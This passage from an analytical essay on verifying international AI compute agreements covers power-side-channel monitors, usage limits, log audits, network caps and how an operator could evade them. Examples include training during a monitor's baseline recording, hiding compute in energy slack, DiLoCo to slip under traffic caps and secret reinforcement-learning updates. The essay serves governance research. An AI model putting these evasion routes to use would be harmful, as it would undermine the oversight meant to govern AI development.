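An inspector can avoid that condition by bringing an instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe round the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. They could recognise training by the optimiser update, which causes a brief, deep dip in power. They tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. The hardest to detect was diluted low-rank adaptation, in which the operator trains only a small add-on to the model and surrounds each update with real inference.

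*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the method closest to the job profiles of 1996. Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 while it did only permitted work (reading prompts, generating answers and standing idle), then flagged any current that looked different, so the method needs no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds.

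The monitor's weakness is its recording of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of permitted work, the monitor raises the alarm almost continuously whenever that work runs, which is a nuisance but easy to notice. If the operator trains during the recording, the monitor will accept training as permitted and raise no alarm. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of data used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one of Kimpson's test runs. The 1996 profiles had the same flaw, since they would accept any program that had been a weapons code from its first run.

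At a much larger scale, inspectors could look for AI training with a meter on the building's power supply. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that tracks this cycle even when its timing drifts, using only two meter readings a second. The researchers tested it on simulated data because companies do not publish measurements from whole facilities. Of eight ways to hide training, only widely varying the amount of work in each step was effective, and in a small test the best version of this method required 93 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. A large battery between the chips and the meter could also even out the power use without slowing training. Inspectors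 would then have to put a meter on the chips' side of the battery, or on the battery itself.

| Study | Instrument | Ordinary training | Hardest disguise tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip's own readings | 98.2% of work classified correctly | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cable | 97% classified correctly | 48–88% detected, at least 98% with a rule for the power dip |
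| Kimpson | Similar probe, compared with recordings of permitted work | At least 99.9% of recorded periods flagged | All flagged, if the recordings are honest |
| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for the building (simulated) | At least 96% of runs detected in five minutes | 87% of runs detected within a day |

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would send inspectors more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for chips that raise them repeatedly or together, so they could miss small hidden jobs. An alarm is also weak evidence of training, because the monitor detects undeclared work of any kind and reacted as strongly to scientific computing as to training. The building meter could misclassify other regular work, such as a large batch of model tests,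 as training.

### Usage limits and the size of a hidden run

The 1996 rules allowed a monthly limit on processor time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI chips sign records of how much computing they have done. An inspector who did not trust those records could try to estimate the amount from electricity use.

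A hypothetical site has 10,000 Nvidia A100s, an older chip that can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The agreement permits one model with 70 billion weights, and the operator declares that it will process 10.4 trillion tokens a month at 500 tokens per second on each chip. That would keep the chips busy for 80 per cent of the month, leaving the rest for quiet periods and repairs.

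In fact the operator has tuned its software to process about 570 tokens a second, so the approved load takes only 70 per cent of the month. The operator has an unreported 10 per cent, or 720,000 chip-hours.

Reading a token takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), so training on one takes about six. For this model that is 420 billion operations per token. If training runs at 40 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, which is an assumption, each chip-hour supplies about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The hidden hours would therefore train a new model of the same size on about:

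720,000 × 4.5 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (420 × 10⁹) ≈ 770 billion tokens

| Unreported share | Chip-hours in a month | Operations | Training tokens for a 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72,000 | 3.2 × 10²² | 77 billion |
| 5% | 360,000 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 385 billion |
| 10% | 720,000 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 770 billion |
| 25% | 1,800,000 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 1.9 trillion |

If the operator also had to vary its work to avoid detection by a power meter, the 93 per cent penalty would reduce the 10 per cent share to about 400 billion tokens.

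From 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The hidden tenth of this site would need about 26 years to reach that threshold. A site with 100,000 H200s has roughly 32 times the capacity, so a tenth of it would reach the threshold in under ten months. Adapting an existing model takes far less computation. With 1 per cent of this site, an operator could train the approved model on another 10 billion tokens in about four days, perhaps to give it a skill the agreement forbids.

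Metering a data centre's electricity may not reveal unpermitted computing, because the energy used per operation varies widely. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a range on an A100 from about 0.8 picojoules for 8-bit arithmetic on zeros to 19.5 for 32-bit arithmetic on data that takes more energy to process. An operator can therefore declare that a job uses a lot of energy per operation, run it in a way that uses less, and use the remaining energy for other computing.

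Researchers calculated the maximum amount of hidden work that an energy meter reading could not rule out, as a fraction of the chip's peak capacity in the declared number format. If inspectors had only the meter reading and the declared format, the maximum was 1.16, so they could rule out almost nothing. The figure can exceed 1 because 8-bit work runs twice as fast as the declared 16-bit work. If inspectors also re-ran the declared work on their own machines and could observe the chip's clock speed, the maximum fell to 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the idle power reduced it to 0.059. These are worst cases, but in a real test the researchers hid work worth up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity while the energy total still looked consistent with the declared work.

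The hidden run in the example uses 10 per cent of the chips' time at 40 per cent of peak speed, or 4 per cent of peak capacity, which is below even the lowest ceiling. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured individual chips and gave no figure for a whole facility, but an energy limit alone would probably not expose this operator. Inspectors might do so by timing the approved model on a trusted machine and finding that it could process 570 tokens a second instead of 500, but the operator would have every reason to give them its slower software.

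### Logs and independent audit

MIRI's design requires much fuller logs than those of the 1990s. The operator must commit in advance to a record of each inference, for example by depositing fingerprints of the records. Inspectors then choose records at random and re-run those inferences on machines they trust, to check that the approved model, given the same prompt, produces the recorded answer.

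Random checks are powerful because the operator does not know which records the inspectors will choose. If 1 per cent of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If only one record in a thousand is false, inspectors need about 3,000 samples for the same confidence. Both sample sizes are very small compared with trillions of tokens.

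When inspectors re-run a computation to check it, their result may differ slightly from the original even if the operator was honest. This is because computers round numbers, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. If inspectors accept approximate matches, an operator can hide information in the small differences. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* reports that inspectors can often reproduce an answer exactly, even without identical hardware, if the operator records enough detail about how the software ran.

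Sampling the log also cannot detect work that was never logged, such as the hidden run in the example. To find it, inspectors would need a second record of what the chips did, from a power meter or the network. Baker and colleagues suggested tamper-evident taps that record random samples of the data passing in and out of each chip or server. The taps work only if they intercept all or almost all of the communication, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) stresses, because one overlooked cable could carry all of a secret job's traffic.

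The 1996 list assigned the quarterly audit to an outside consultant approved by both governments. MIRI's equivalent safeguard is to repeat the calculation on several different trusted computers, so that a flaw or secret back door in one would make its result differ from the others.

### Resident staff and inspections

The exporter's representatives at a supercomputer site helped certify programs and take data samples. Resident inspectors at an AI site would spend more time looking after instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp thought a probe on the power cable would probably require continuous on-site monitoring, since the operator could otherwise move or bypass it.

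Staff would have to be present when anyone recorded the permitted work for Kimpson's monitor, to make sure that no training was running. They would also have to repeat the recording over several days, because in one of his checks a monitor based on a single short session flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted work on other days. They should occasionally run known training to see whether the alarm goes off. Kimpson found that ordinary training is too easy a test, because a corrupted monitor can still catch it while missing training that is better disguised. Staff would therefore need a supply of realistically disguised training runs.

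Visiting inspectors could check serial numbers and look for undeclared chips, batteries and cables. The example site has 1,250 servers with eight chips each, so a few inspectors could count everything in a day or two. They could also compare the fingerprints of the models in memory with the approved list. But an operator with an hour's warning could stop a training run and reload the approved model, just as the owner of a supercomputer could replace a weapons code with a weather forecast.

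### Restricting the network

The safeguard plans kept supercomputers off outside networks. In an AI data centre, the network links inside the building also matter, because training depends on them and inference barely needs them.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, proposed capping the traffic between servers. They estimated that a server training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would exchange around 100 gigabytes a second with other servers. A server that only ran the model would need about 1 megabyte a second. In tests on two servers with two A100s each, training produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic a second, while text, image and video generation all stayed below 1 megabyte. They therefore set the limit at 1 megabyte a second.

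The obvious way round the cap is to exchange results less often. A method called DiLoCo lets each server train alone for hundreds of steps before it combines its results with the others. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried it with exchanges every 500 steps, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but they concluded that the cap still held. The arithmetic for the 70-billion-weight model supports this. One full set of 16-bit adjustments is 140 gigabytes, which takes 39 hours to send at 1 megabyte a second, while 500 training steps at ten seconds each take less than an hour and a half. An operator could compress the adjustments or train only a small add-on, so the cap is much better at stopping large new models than small changes to old ones.

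Loading the approved model onto a server takes the same 39 hours under the cap, so inspectors would have to allow an exception, which the operator could try to use to move other weights. The prototype also relied on monitoring software on the operator's own machines. A physical limit in the network equipment would be harder to defeat, and the company Amodo has built a prototype of one.

In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, RAND, an American research institute, described a design with stricter limits on outside links. Data would pass through one-way connections, the software would be fixed and few people could enter. RAND intended this to protect models from theft, but the same features would help an inspector. They would also make the site unsuitable for most commercial work, and RAND recommended it for national security, emergency services and pilot projects. Inspectors would still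 have to examine any data that left by the permitted route. Rinberg (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed checking a model's answers for signs that someone is using them to smuggle out weights.

### Permitted work for a forbidden purpose

In the cases discussed so far, a good enough instrument could distinguish forbidden work from permitted work, but in reinforcement learning the two overlap. A model attempts many tasks, another program scores the attempts, and training then strengthens whatever scored well. Producing and scoring the attempts is mostly inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an online essay, describes how a developer could exploit this by producing attempts on the 95 per cent of its chips under inspection and calculating the updates to the model on the other 5 per cent at a secret site. Training might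 then continue at close to its previous efficiency.

If the monitored site had 10,000 chips, the secret one would need only about 530. Moving the attempts to the secret site would be easy, because a month's output from the monitored site, at two bytes a token, is about 21 terabytes, which fits on a few disk drives. Getting the improved model back would be harder, because it would have a new fingerprint. Under the approved-models rule, the developer would have to get each new version approved or run it without the inspectors noticing. The developer could instead keep the new model at the secret site and train it on attempts from the old one, but these would become less useful as the two models diverged. The list of approved models would therefore obstruct this scheme more than any power meter could, provided the inspectors actually checked the weights.

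Nothing similar protects against AI research agents, programs in which an approved model reads papers, writes code, plans experiments and analyses the results with little human help. Suppose the agreement forbids using the site to develop better AI. An agent improving a training program would use the same model and perform the same calculations as an agent improving a bank's accounting software, with the same power profile and the same modest traffic. Logs of time and tokens would not distinguish them, so an inspector would have to read the prompts and answers.

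Even that might not be enough. A faster way to multiply matrices is useful for both weather forecasting and AI training, and an operator could split a project into pieces that each look innocent. One American official had raised the same objection to the Cray in Tel Aviv, because aircraft and missile calculations look so alike. A human inspector cannot read trillions of tokens, so another AI model would have to do most of the sorting, and the operator could experiment to find its mistakes.

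*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that totals such as the split between training and inference are too coarse to catch secret AI development. The author wants inspectors to verify individual pieces of work. That would help show which model ran and what it produced, but the purpose of the output would still be a matter of judgement.

An agreement could restrict AI research indirectly, by limiting how many tokens the operator's own research staff may use or by requiring outside customers to account for most of the load. An operator could evade these limits with false customers. Inspectors could also look for training, since AI research usually needs experiments and experiments involve training. Large experiments would be fairly easy to detect, but the 1 per cent share in the example would supply enough computing for a great many small ones.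 A ban on AI research at an inference site would probably deter a law-abiding company whose staff might report a breach, but with the methods now available, inspectors could not enforce it against a government that meant to cheat.

### What inspectors would learn

Closer inspection of the work exposes more of the operator's secrets. A log of prompts may contain patients' records, a company's plans or military questions, and the model's weights are the developer's main asset. India refused to have Americans live at its research institute in Bangalore when far less was at risk.

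Even instruments that measure only power could let a foreign inspector spy on a data centre if their readings are precise enough. Rahman and Tajdari describe such readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no weights, data or program text. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite work in which researchers used physical emissions to recover the structure and even the weights of neural networks. Others reconstructed users' text from the way some models divide their work among internal components.

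Cruder measurements may reduce the risk. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 10 million samples a second, but their classifier did almost as well with one sample in every 256. The building meter needs just two samples a second, though it can detect only large training runs. Both governments could agree on the slowest instrument that works and process its readings on site, so that only an alarm leaves the building.

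For logs, the usual remedy is a sealed checking machine. The operator feeds it the sampled records and the approved weights, and it repeats the calculation and reports only whether the answers match. MIRI's design also keeps the machine disconnected from outside networks and wipes its memory. The inspectors need to know that the machine does not report false matches, and the operator needs to know that it does not keep copies. Arms control researchers have worked on a similar problem, which is how to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design to inspectors. Kimpson notes that the difficult part there is showing that the reference warhead is authentic, much as his own method needs an honest recording.

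Cryptography may eventually replace the sealed machine. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator can convince inspectors that it ran a calculation correctly without showing them the data or the weights. MIRI keeps this as an alternative for when the technique matures, because producing the proofs still takes a great deal of computing. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, call the extra computing for existing proof systems prohibitive and propose a kind that needs less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) attributes much of the computing to steps other than matrix multiplication, which is fairly easy to prove. The operator also has to commit to the huge set of weights and return to it repeatedly. Most special chips for producing proofs speed up only two of the operations involved, and proofs of AI work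 also need a lot of computing for others.

A proof also covers only the work the operator chose to declare. It could confirm that the approved model answered requests totalling 10.4 trillion tokens without showing what the chips did with the other 10 per cent of the month. To find that out, inspectors would still need a meter or a limit on the network, and an agreement on how much those may reveal.
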